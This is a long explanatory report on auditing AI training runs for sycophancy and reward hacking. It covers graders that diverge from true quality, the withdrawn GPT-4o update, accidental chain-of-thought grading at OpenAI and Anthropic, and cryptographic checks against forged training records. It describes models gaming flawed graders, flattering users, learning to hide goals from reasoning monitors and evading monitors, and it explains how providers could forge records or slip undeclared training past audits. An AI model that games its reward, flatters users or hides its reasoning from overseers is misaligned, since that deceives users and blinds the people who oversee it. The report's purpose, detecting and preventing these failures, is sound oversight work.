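When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and a second model, the padding returned but did less damage. The grader that ignored padding lowered the model's true score by 0.017 to 0.096 points, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. The score was lower in all ten repeat runs, by more than two standard errors in seven. The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller effect, but none accounted for it. The task is narrow, and they trained no model with more than 4 billion weights.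 The experiment is good evidence that reward and true score can diverge, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how far they would diverge in a commercial assistant.

The researchers got a better warning from testing the graders before training. They wrote explanations of known quality and counted how often each grader preferred the worse of two. The grader that ignored padding preferred the worse one 21% of the time, and the grader that checked only decisions did so 50% of the time, the same as chance. An auditor could test a sycophancy reward the same way, by pairing honest corrections with flattering answers and counting how often the flattering one scores higher.

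### Why a fuller record doesn't solve the problem

Moya and colleagues, whose digit task produced a model that was almost always accepted and almost always wrong, prove that more data from the training run isn't enough, in general, for an auditor to detect reward hacking. Two worlds can have the same grader, yet every answer it accepts is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Because the grader returns the same verdicts in both worlds, training takes the same course and leaves the same records. Any alarm based only on those records therefore goes off equally often in both.

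The proof holds even if the record contains every prompt, answer, verdict, weight and gradient, as long as nobody adds independent information about which answers are correct. Without that information, nobody can find the grader's mistakes by analysing its scores. A person who reads the answers and knows that antibiotics don't cure flu does add such information, so the result is not an argument against inspecting records.

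Some arithmetic shows how the two quantities can part:

share of correct answers = share accepted × (1 − share of accepted answers that are wrong)

Suppose the grader accepts 60% of answers at first, and 30% of those are wrong, so 42% of all answers are correct. Training then raises acceptance to 80%. The reward curve is the same whether 40% or 50% of the accepted answers are now wrong, but at 40% the model has improved, with 48% of all answers correct, and at 50% it has got worse, with only 40% correct.

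In simple simulations by Moya and colleagues, the outcome depended on how common the accepted mistakes were at the start. When they made up 10% of accepted answers, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Accepted mistakes can become more common because the more often the model makes them, the more they contribute to each update. The digit experiment was more artificial than a normal training run. It used a model with only half a billion weights, and the researchers had first trained it on a mixture in which 30% of the examples exploited the grader's weakness.

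### When the two rise together

Reward and true performance often improve together, and two projects on computer code show what determines whether they do. Both used a program verifier, software that proves a program meets a formal specification for every possible input.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) first saw the share of programs that passed verification rise from 2.2% to 58.1%. This rise was misleading because the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work over several turns, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

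In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) guarded against such exploits from the beginning by penalising any program that altered its specification or assumed what it was supposed to prove. Cheating therefore always scored below an honest partial attempt. On held-out tasks based on real software projects, the share of verified programs rose from 56.3% to 100%. When the model also had to fix the underlying problem in the project's code, the share of fixes that passed the project's own withheld tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. The gain on the withheld tests confirms that the improvement was real, although it is smaller than the gain measured by the verifier.

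A sycophancy reward has no equivalent of a formal proof. The nearest substitute for the withheld tests is a set of human judgments that the provider never uses in training.

### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them. If so, sycophancy is reward hacking with the user as the flawed grader. The GPT‑4o update that OpenAI withdrew fits this description well and also shows how a provider's tests can share a weakness with its reward.

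According to OpenAI, the reward from users' thumbs ratings was one of several changes in the update that had each looked beneficial alone. Its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered areas such as maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions to the new and old models, using measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These measures capture much the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win, so good results were weak evidence that the reward was sound.

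OpenAI knew that some expert testers had doubts but launched because users had reacted well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Neither of its accounts includes a reward curve. If the curve rose, as it should when training works as designed, it would only have strengthened the case for launching.

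OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and user metrics look good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned trials with volunteers for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

For GPT‑5, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as part of the training reward. On its offline test, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT‑4o to 0.052 for the main GPT‑5 model. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users.

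The figures from real traffic are the stronger evidence, because they come from a random sample of what users received. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader produced the training reward and the test results. If one grader produced both, the model may have partly learned to avoid the kinds of flattery the grader detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement over the obvious kind, but warns that training against a particular misbehaviour won't work in the long term.

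### What the curves are still good for

An auditor can use curves to look for training that the provider hasn't declared, because each stage should start at about the reward the model had when the previous stage ended. If a model earns an average reward of 0.55 after supervised fine-tuning, but the declared reinforcement learning run starts at 0.70 with the same grader and prompts, either someone trained the model in between or the run started from a different checkpoint. Missing step numbers could also be a sign of undeclared training.

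Sudden changes in the curve are also worth investigating. The process rule drafted earlier makes the provider log every change to a reward signal or its weight, so the auditor can compare jumps in the curve with entries in the log. A jump without an entry isn't proof of a breach. In one of the runs by Arunkumar and colleagues, the true score ended at 0.083 instead of 0.678, even though the grader was the same, because the training software lacked a routine limit on the size of each update.

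An auditor needs to know how much results vary between runs that differ only in their seeds to judge whether a difference between two curves is meaningful. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the final loss of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of about 0.008 across such runs. Two of these runs would rarely differ by more than about 0.02, so seed variation would be unlikely to explain a gap of 0.1. The auditor needs a separate measurement of this variation for other model sizes and training recipes.

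The gap between the rewards on training and held-out prompts shows whether a model has learned habits that work only on its training prompts. If the reward is 0.95 on training prompts and 0.70 on held-out ones, the training curve greatly overstates what users will get. But a small gap doesn't show that the grader is sound. In the padding experiment, the flawed grader gave the model 1.000 in training and 0.940 on held-out cases, while the true score was 0.667. The held-out answers therefore need a different grader, preferably a person.

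The auditor can also ask for curves of simple behaviours that the reward doesn't measure. The padding showed up early as a rise in the number of features cited, while answer length looked normal. For sycophancy, useful curves would show how often the assistant agrees with users' true claims and how often it agrees with their false ones. If agreement with false claims rises while the reward improves, the auditor has a specific reason to examine the grader.

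The most useful curve plots the true failure rate, which the imagined law already requires the provider to record during training. With 1,000 graded answers at each checkpoint, chance could easily explain a rise from 1% to 2% at one checkpoint, but not at several in a row.

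## Checking training records for what was actually rewarded

An auditor enforcing the sycophancy rule needs to know what earned the scores as well as how high they went, and a reward curve shows only the second. The auditor can find out what was rewarded from the training records if they are complete and genuine. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that some of their graders had seen material the companies meant to keep out of the reward.

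### What a record has to hold

The imagined law already requires providers to log every reward signal, its weight and every change to either, but an outsider needs more than that to reconstruct the objective. In the table, an episode is one attempt at a task in reinforcement learning, including the prompt, the model's reasoning and answer, and the score.

| Item in the record | What an auditor can learn from it |
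|---|---|
| Every version of the reward code | How the program turned graders' verdicts into a reward, and when that changed |
| Grader prompts, and the version of any model used as a grader | Whether the instructions favoured flattery, for instance by asking for the answer the user will enjoy |
| The exact input each grader received | Whether a grader saw something it shouldn't have, such as the model's private reasoning |
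| The weight of each reward term | How much accuracy the model could profitably trade for approval |
| Data mixtures | Which examples the model imitated, in what proportions and with what weights |
| Checkpoints | When a habit first appeared, since the auditor can test each saved copy |
| Changes made during the run | Whether the provider replaced a grader or dropped a type of task partway through |

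The weights determine how much approval an answer must gain to make up for lost accuracy. If accuracy has 80% of the weight and approval 20%, an answer that loses 0.1 in accuracy earns a higher reward only if it gains more than 0.4 in approval. At equal weights, a gain of just over 0.1 is enough.

Training examples have weights too. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, quotes the company's account of a dataset meant to teach a model to report its own bad behaviour. A bug gave every model turn in the dataset a weight of 1, so the model learned the bad behaviour as well as the reporting. That early version did worse on several tests, including one for sycophancy. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from before it had added the dataset. An auditor who read the conversations without their weights would have missed the fault.

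Changes during a run can alter the objective even if nobody edits a grader. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. An environment is a family of tasks with its own prompts, tools and grader, so removing some of them changes what the remaining training rewards. Anthropic also built a classifier to monitor these environments and modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. The record should show whether such a classifier's verdicts ever affect the reward.

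### How OpenAI's graders came to see the chain of thought

OpenAI has tried to keep its models' chain of thought from affecting the reward. Suppose an assistant writes in its reasoning, "The user loves this business plan, so I'll praise it," and then praises it. A grader that reads the reasoning may give the answer a low score. The model can earn a higher score either by answering honestly or by omitting that sentence from its reasoning and flattering the user as before. If training reinforces the second response, the reasoning becomes less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Researchers call this usefulness monitorability.

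OpenAI disclosed on 7 May 2026 that some graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought during training. It found the fault after building a system to detect this kind of grading automatically and running it on past training runs, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation to which OpenAI had shown a draft of its report. According to the news post *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, the affected models included GPT‑5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT‑5.1 to GPT‑5.4 and the mini models from GPT‑5.3 to GPT‑5.4.

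Outsiders had not noticed the mistake. Redwood Research's earlier post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised Anthropic for the same mistake and praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding it, partly because OpenAI's models seemed to describe their intent to misbehave quite readily in their reasoning.

For GPT‑5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. Redwood found it unclear how much of the model's reinforcement learning this percentage covered. A disclosure rule should therefore define the total used to calculate the percentage, as well as the share being reported.

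OpenAI tested for damage in two ways. First, it compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see the reasoning and had slightly different prompts. Second, it tracked a monitorability score from an earlier paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also retrained GPT‑5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it didn't retrain GPT‑5.4 Thinking.

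Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that the training was unlikely to have done substantial harm. Redwood's reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would have had about deploying the models without it. His main doubt was about small effects. Two graders with different prompts might disagree 3% of the time anyway, which would hide a 1% change caused by seeing the reasoning.

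A small change could still matter if it always pushed in the same direction. Redwood's example is a model that mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes and gets a lower reward each time. That would be only 15 episodes per million (1.5% × 0.1%; the review gives ten times this figure, apparently by mistake). Over a very large run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while keeping it. Its reasoning would otherwise look normal, so the monitorability score would stay the same.

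Whether such weak pressure is enough to make reasoning harder to monitor depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood guessed that the run might have used ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If the grader saw the reasoning in 1.5% of episodes and this changed its score in 1% of those, 1.5 billion tokens could have been affected. That might be more training than almost any study of how quickly monitorability deteriorates has used.

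OpenAI had run experiments on this question. In all but one, more samples were under pressure from graders that saw the reasoning than in the training of any affected released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But a model might learn to hide rare remarks about its goals at a different speed, so the reviewer asked for experiments on that. He estimated a 3% chance, roughly, that the models had learned to suppress these or other worrying remarks.

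Even in that case, Redwood expected the reasoning to reveal most attempts at harmful action. The greater harm would be losing evidence that a model was misaligned in the first place. Later models could also inherit the habit if developers trained them on the affected models' outputs.

A provider can also damage monitorability without showing any reasoning to a grader. Rewarding only the final answer sometimes changes the reasoning too, and Redwood thinks either this effect or inherited habits could easily matter more than the accidental grading. Records showing that graders never saw the reasoning rule out only one cause, so an auditor still has to test the finished model.

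### Anthropic's repeated leaks

Anthropic had disclosed a larger leak a month earlier. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, dated 7 April 2026, reported that about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes had exposed the chain of thought to the reward. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training.

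According to the August report's revised figures, as Mowshowitz quotes them, Mythos Preview had trained on leaked reasoning in 5.1% of episodes, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2.7%, Opus 4.7 in 1.4%, Opus 4.8 in 0.27% and Opus 4.6 in 0.2%. He calls these lower bounds. The August figures count only episodes used in training, while the April figure of 8% for Mythos Preview may have counted others, so the fall to 5.1% doesn't necessarily mean that the leak was smaller than Anthropic first thought. Anthropic also admitted that it had found more leaks after believing almost all of them were gone.

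Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic believes the leaks substantially reduced Mythos Preview's monitorability, as measured by SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the same document, adds that Mythos Preview had the highest leakage rate and was noticeably better at concealing misbehaviour from monitors that could read its reasoning. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessor, so the leaks may not fully explain its success at concealment.

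Redwood attributed the leaks to a weak process. It guessed that many teams had built environments separately and nobody was responsible for checking them all. It roughly estimated that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of weeks. It also noted that Anthropic's safety claims did not rely much on the chain of thought, so protecting it had not been a priority.

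### How many episodes to read

If a share p of episodes is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one faulty episode is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to the reported shares.

| Model | Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April figure | 8% | over 99.9% | 36 |
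| Mythos Preview, August figure | 5.1% | 99.5% | 58 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| GPT‑5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% | 213 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% | 1,109 |
| Opus 4.6, August figure | 0.2% | 18% | 1,497 |
| Opus 4.6, earlier error | under 0.01% | under 1% | about 30,000 or more |

Redwood Research suggested that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have exposed the 8% leak. At that rate, about eight of the 100 would contain a leaked chain of thought, so the check would probably work if the reader knew that the chain of thought shouldn't be there. The same check would usually have missed the leaks in Opus 4.6 and 4.8.

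Webull, a brokerage that carried news of the August report, says that Anthropic's new controls aim to bring leakage below 0.1% of episodes. An auditor can check this compliance target for training by counting leaks in a random sample of episodes. To support it with 95% confidence, the auditor needs 2,995 episodes with no leaks. That is too many to read closely, but a program can search them if the record contains the exact input to each grader.

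If the record lacks those inputs, the auditor can rerun the grader. The blog post on Anthropic's report and Redwood both describe the method:

1. Take a random episode and keep the final answer unchanged.
2. Replace the reasoning with different text.
3. Run the grader on both versions and compare the scores.

A grader may score the same text differently each time, so the auditor has to repeat each comparison and look for a difference larger than that variation. But the reasoning was visible to OpenAI's graders without any easily measured effect on their scores, so this test might have missed the leak. A more sensitive test puts a unique string in the reasoning and searches for it in the grader's input, which detects a leak even if the reasoning doesn't affect the score.

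The auditor also has to check that the search program works. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, a classifier for biological risks failed to run on conversations with Anthropic's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting that switched off blocking had also switched off the classifier's logging, so about 133 million conversations produced no alerts. An auditor who saw only the empty alert log might have concluded that nothing was wrong. The auditor can test the search program by planting 20 episodes with exposed reasoning among the real ones. If the program finds all 20, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 14% of leaks of the same kind.

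### Sampling every environment

A random sample can miss a fault that affects only one environment. Suppose a provider trains on 50 environments, and one that supplies 0.5% of all episodes always shows the reasoning to its grader. A random sample of 250 episodes would have only a 71% chance of including any from that environment. Drawing five episodes from each environment also requires 250 episodes, but is certain to find the fault. This is stratified sampling, which the sycophancy rule already uses for its three kinds of message.

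The stratified sample has a larger advantage if the faulty environment exposes the reasoning in only some episodes. If 30% of its episodes do, the stratified sample has an 83% chance of including a leak, compared with 31% for the random sample.

Real leaks can be concentrated in this way. According to a description quoted in a reader's comment on Redwood Research's post, the fault affected only computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. An auditor who sampled only coding tasks would have missed it, however many episodes they read.

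Sampling the same number of episodes from each environment works poorly when a fault is rare and occurs in a large environment. Suppose one environment supplies half of all episodes and leaks in 0.5% of them. Five episodes from it would include a leak only 2.5% of the time, while 250 random episodes from the whole run would include one 47% of the time. The auditor should therefore draw a few episodes from every environment and the rest at random from the whole run. Any estimate of the overall share of faulty episodes then has to correct for the uneven sampling.

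The stage of training that a sample comes from also matters. Opus 4.6's earlier error was rare overall but concentrated near the end of training, where Redwood thinks training may have more influence on behaviour. If a run had a million episodes and 100 faulty ones, all in the last 10,000, about 300 random episodes from that final part would probably reveal the fault. A random sample from the whole run would need about 30,000 episodes to have the same chance. The log of changes shows where else to look, since any edit to the reward code can introduce a new error.

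To check the sycophancy rule, the auditor could search the same sample for approval signals. A customer-service environment might give its grader the user's star rating even though the provider had removed ratings everywhere else. The average weight of approval across the whole run would be tiny, but the assistant could still learn to flatter customers.

### Safety cases for training runs

Records let an auditor find faults, but they don't show what the provider thinks the evidence proves. The provider explains that in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries.

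Because a model can cause harm before release, a safety case for training would have to come earlier. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber tests, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI later promised stricter alignment requirements "throughout a model's lifecycle". A regulator could make such a promise binding by requiring an accepted safety case before a large run starts, and again at set checkpoints before it continues.

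For sycophancy, the provider might have to support these claims:

- No grader sees users' ratings or the chain of thought. The evidence would be a search of all grader inputs and a hand check of episodes from every environment.
- The graders prefer honest corrections to flattering answers, as shown by test pairs of known quality.
- False affirmations are not becoming more common. The provider would count them on fresh prompts at each checkpoint.
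- A named executive will stop the run if any of this changes, at thresholds fixed in advance.

The provider writes its own safety case and can present thin evidence persuasively. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about Anthropic's August report, which argues in part that monitoring would have revealed serious misalignment. He replies that Anthropic did not notice an evaluation in which its AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times, until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past runs. A claim that the provider would have noticed a problem should therefore come with a test, such as planting faults to see whether the provider notices them.

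### Access, secrecy and independence

The less an outsider trusts the provider, the more evidence they need to see. Redwood Research judged OpenAI's evidence by three standards. The conclusion looked very reasonable if the reviewer assumed that the missing facts favoured OpenAI, and somewhat weaker if he ignored claims that came without evidence. If he assumed that OpenAI had selected facts to persuade readers, the report was "absolutely not convincing". A regulator deciding whether to impose a fine should apply a standard closer to the last one, which requires access to the records themselves.

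Providers have legitimate reasons to keep some of this material private, because reward code and data mixtures are valuable to competitors and some details could help people misuse a model. But OpenAI also kept the size of its run private, which Redwood considered the most important fact missing from the published report. Review before publication did help, because OpenAI added information to the post that answered the reviewer's most important questions.

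One compromise is to show the auditor more than the public sees. Before publishing its *2025 pilot risk report*, Anthropic removed commercially sensitive text and details that could increase misuse, but it gave the full version to an internal stress-testing team and to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. A regulator could require the same for training records and have the auditor publish the sample size, the number of faults and a list of anything the provider withheld.

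Access alone doesn't make a reviewer independent. Redwood wrote its review because OpenAI chose to share a draft, and Redwood used the review to invite other companies to send similar documents. A reviewer that depends on companies to share documents has some reason not to offend them. Even so, METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026) used non-public material from Anthropic and concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

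A company can also give a body other than management a say in choosing the reviewer. According to Anthropic (2026), since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request external reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. Because the Trust can choose not to request a review, this arrangement gives outsiders less assurance than a mandatory review would.

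Evaluators embedded in the company are better placed to check a run during training. They could see a grader change on the day it happened and ask the engineer why. But they might come to share their colleagues' assumptions, and the company could restrict their access if they became inconvenient. An auditor with legal powers could demand the records and report to the authority, although a yearly visit might come months after a faulty run had ended. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) says that OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements and will support state legislation until Congress acts. Whether such laws help with training objectives will depend on whether they give auditors the records as well as the provider's summary.

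For the sycophancy law, an embedded evaluator could check samples throughout training, and a legally appointed auditor could later recheck some of them and draw new ones. The auditor should choose the episodes, because the provider could leave out the environment with the fault. The provider should also keep the records for as long as it sells the model or trains new models on its outputs, since OpenAI could find its error only because it still had past runs to search.

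## Proving that a declared training run produced the model

Suppose a provider gives an auditor a finished assistant and training records that show a reward that penalises factual errors and contains no signal for users' approval. The provider could have trained the assistant on thumbs-up ratings and forged the records afterwards. If the forged records are complete and consistent, the auditor can't detect this by reading them more closely. The auditor needs evidence that the recorded run produced this model, and the provider will want to supply it without revealing its data, code or weights.

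Most methods for checking a declared training run repeat only small parts of it, because repeating the whole run wouldn't work for a large model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gives several reasons. The provider would have to reveal its secrets, the repeat would use as much computing as the original, and hardware noise would make the two runs drift apart even if the provider were honest.

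### Committing to a run and repeating parts of it

These methods rely on cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A provider that gives a regulator the hash of a dataset has therefore committed itself to that dataset without revealing it.

The basic protocol works like this:

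1. Before training, the provider deposits hashes of its code, settings, training data and starting weights.
2. During training, it saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and hashes each one.
3. After training, it seals the record by depositing the full chain of hashes, which ends with the hash of the released model.
4. Only then does the auditor choose random segments of the run, each lying between two checkpoints.
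5. The provider hands over the two checkpoints and the training data for each chosen segment, and the auditor confirms that they match the hashes.
6. The auditor re-runs each segment from its first checkpoint and compares the result with the second.

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) combined hashed data, checkpoints and partial re-execution, and noted that checking fewer training segments saves work but gives less assurance. Jia and colleagues developed a similar procedure in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) so that developers could prove they had trained a model they claimed to own.

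*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies the protocol to fine-tuning that a client has outsourced to an untrusted company. It stresses that a checkpoint must hold the complete training state. Besides the weights, this includes the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, the position in the data, the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random number generator. If any of these is missing, an honest replay can diverge from the original run.

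The auditor also has to check that the segments form one continuous run. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, acknowledge that their protocol, as described, doesn't require this, so someone could cheat by committing segments from one run and submitting the model from another. This check takes little work, because the auditor only has to confirm from the hashes that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends at the released model.

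If the provider serves the model only through its own website or programming interface, the auditor must also confirm that users get answers from those weights. For example, the auditor can run a random sample of real prompts on the committed model and compare its answers with the ones users received.

### How much cheating a sample can find

An auditor who re-runs k randomly chosen segments has a 1 − (1 − s)^k chance of catching an alteration, where s is the altered share of the run. The same formula gives the chance of finding a faulty episode in a sample. With 300 checks, the auditor catches an alteration of 1% of the run about 95% of the time. But if the provider altered only one of 10,000 segments, the auditor would find it only 3% of the time, and would have to re-run 95% of the training to raise that chance to 95%.

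Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on small networks by faking part of each training run and checking ten segments. When 10% of the run was fake, at most 35% of the cheats should have escaped by the formula, but between 31% and 49% did, depending on the type of network. They traced the highest escape rate mostly to unlucky draws. When half of the run was fake, the check caught every cheat.

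Whether one altered segment matters depends on what the provider wants to achieve. If a provider rewarded approval throughout 2% of the run, an auditor making 300 checks would catch it 99.8% of the time. But a short round of fine-tuning on flattering answers might fit into a single segment near the end. The auditor should therefore sample each training stage separately. If pretraining fills 9,900 segments and post-training only 100, it makes sense to re-run all of post-training and sample pretraining.

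Shavit notes that one checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes, so storing every checkpoint until the end of the run is expensive. Nguyen and colleagues reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by randomly drawing segments to check after each pass through the data and letting the trainer delete the others. However, if the total number of checks is fixed, a trainer who has seen them all knows that the rest of the run won't be checked and can fake it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of a check, so that the trainer can't use past checks to predict later ones.

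Xia and colleagues tried to make each check more useful by sampling more heavily from suspicious training steps. Their system ranks steps by how unusual they look, based on the reported change in loss and the size of the weight update. In test runs on a model with 7 billion weights, the top group contained 9 of 15 steps where the researchers had changed the learning rate, but only 1 of 15 where they had skipped an update. On a smaller model, this approach cut the time for a complete audit by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate tests. When the skipped updates all fell outside the top group, the audit took 38% longer than with random sampling.

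The researchers knew which steps they had altered when they set the number of checks, but a real auditor wouldn't. A provider can also smooth the figures it reports. The random part of the sample is therefore still essential.

### When an honest replay doesn't match

Computers round numbers during training, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time and ends at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics chips add thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that can vary between runs and between types of chip, and training compounds the differences.

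The usual solution is to accept a replay that ends close enough to the recorded checkpoint. *Proof-of-Learning* has to keep the replayed segments short so that errors don't build up. Its experiments used classifiers trained on 50,000 small images.

A tolerance also lets some cheating pass. Nguyen and colleagues measure the error as the distance between the replayed and recorded weights, divided by the distance the weights moved during the replay. An honest segment should score near 0, and a segment the trainer never computed scores 1. They set the tolerance from the errors in their own honest runs, and for one type of network it ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one test, a segment passed even though the trainer had computed only 35 of its 50 steps, because its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65.

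Removing the noise altogether would be better. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh worked on re-execution that controls rounding differences between machines. Xia and colleagues place that work among several schemes for optimistic verification, in which a result stands unless someone disputes it, in which case an arbiter decides. If training is exactly reproducible, two parties who disagree about a run with 10,000 checkpoints can find the first mismatch in about 14 comparisons by repeatedly halving the stretch in dispute. The arbiter then has to re-run only one segment.

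Exact replay now works on fairly large models, at least for fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so these results don't show that exact replay would work for pretraining across thousands of chips.

### Ruling out forged records

A replay shows that a segment's training data leads from its first checkpoint to its second, but not that the provider's model was actually trained that way. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish two requirements in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The declared run must produce the claimed results, and it must be infeasible in practice to produce a declaration that passes without carrying out that run. Researchers have shown that some early schemes failed the second requirement because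 they could be forged.

How much a forger will spend on a fake training record depends on the motive. Someone falsely claiming to own a model wants a forgery that costs less than training. A provider hiding an illegal reward already has the model and the true record, and Shavit points out that it might be willing to spend twice the original computing budget on a convincing fake.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed extra tests for proving which data a developer used. As Baker and colleagues describe them, the starting weights and the order of the data must be verifiably random, so that the developer can't choose them to steer training towards a particular result. The auditor also checks for sudden jumps in the weights, which could show that someone has joined two different runs. Models briefly memorise what they have just seen, so the auditor can also test whether a checkpoint that supposedly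 follows batch 500 does unusually well on that batch.

The memorisation test is weaker at detecting extra data. Liu and Sharma (2026) object in *Training Witnesses* that a model can memorise all the declared batches in the right order and still have trained on undeclared ones in between. A provider could secretly add flattering conversations to the run this way. Baker and colleagues consider the random ordering and memorisation checks powerful defences, but note that testing has been limited and new attacks remain possible.

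A developer can also cheat in the training code. Baker and colleagues describe a "training" program that reads ready-made weights hidden in its data and copies them into the model. Every replay would match, because it would copy the same hidden weights. The auditor therefore has to inspect the code, for example by confirming that it computes a loss, takes a gradient and changes the weights only through the declared update rule.

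### Cost and scale

Liu and Sharma reduce the work of checking by taking a fingerprint of the model at every update. Their system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix to get a much smaller set of numbers, then hashes the result. A secret change to the model must either alter the fingerprint or affect many weights at once, and occasional replays can catch widespread changes more easily. On language models of up to 2 billion weights, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. A verifier can also use the record to check whether a particular example was in the training data. For instance, an auditor could check that a known set of flattering conversations was left out.

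These low costs depend on a protected program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate this program. A regulator facing a provider with a large security team might not want to rely on that assumption.

Nguyen and colleagues found that verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model. This includes a full-length reference run by the verifier, used to judge whether a submitted run's gradient statistics looked normal. Re-executing ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. The statistics contributed little because they couldn't distinguish genuine runs from fakes that copied real figures, so a regulator with limited computing resources could concentrate on re-executing segments. However, the largest network tested had only half a million weights.

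In a large run of 10,000 segments, 300 segments account for 3% of the original computing. That much computing is expensive for a frontier model, but a provider that wants to sell the model can probably afford it.

### Checking a run without seeing it

In the replay protocol, the auditor sees the data and checkpoints for each chosen segment. The provider may refuse to share them, or the regulator may not want to be responsible for protecting them. Shavit's solution is a trusted cluster, a group of computers that both sides have inspected and that has no outside connection. The provider first gives the regulator only hashes. It later loads the real records into the cluster, which re-runs the segments and reports whether they match. The regulator can also use the cluster to check the records against the rule, for instance by searching the reward code for an approval signal.

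Zero-knowledge proofs could make the cluster unnecessary. These cryptographic proofs show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called ZkAudit. The provider commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then request calculations on the hidden data. For sycophancy, they could ask how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer, without seeing the conversations.

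The difficulty is that training is slow to prove. It is much harder to prove than the production of a single answer because it consists of a long series of dependent, often random steps. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each update for a model with 10 million weights. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, one update of a 7-billion-weight model would take up to 12 minutes to prove, and 100,000 updates would take more than two years.

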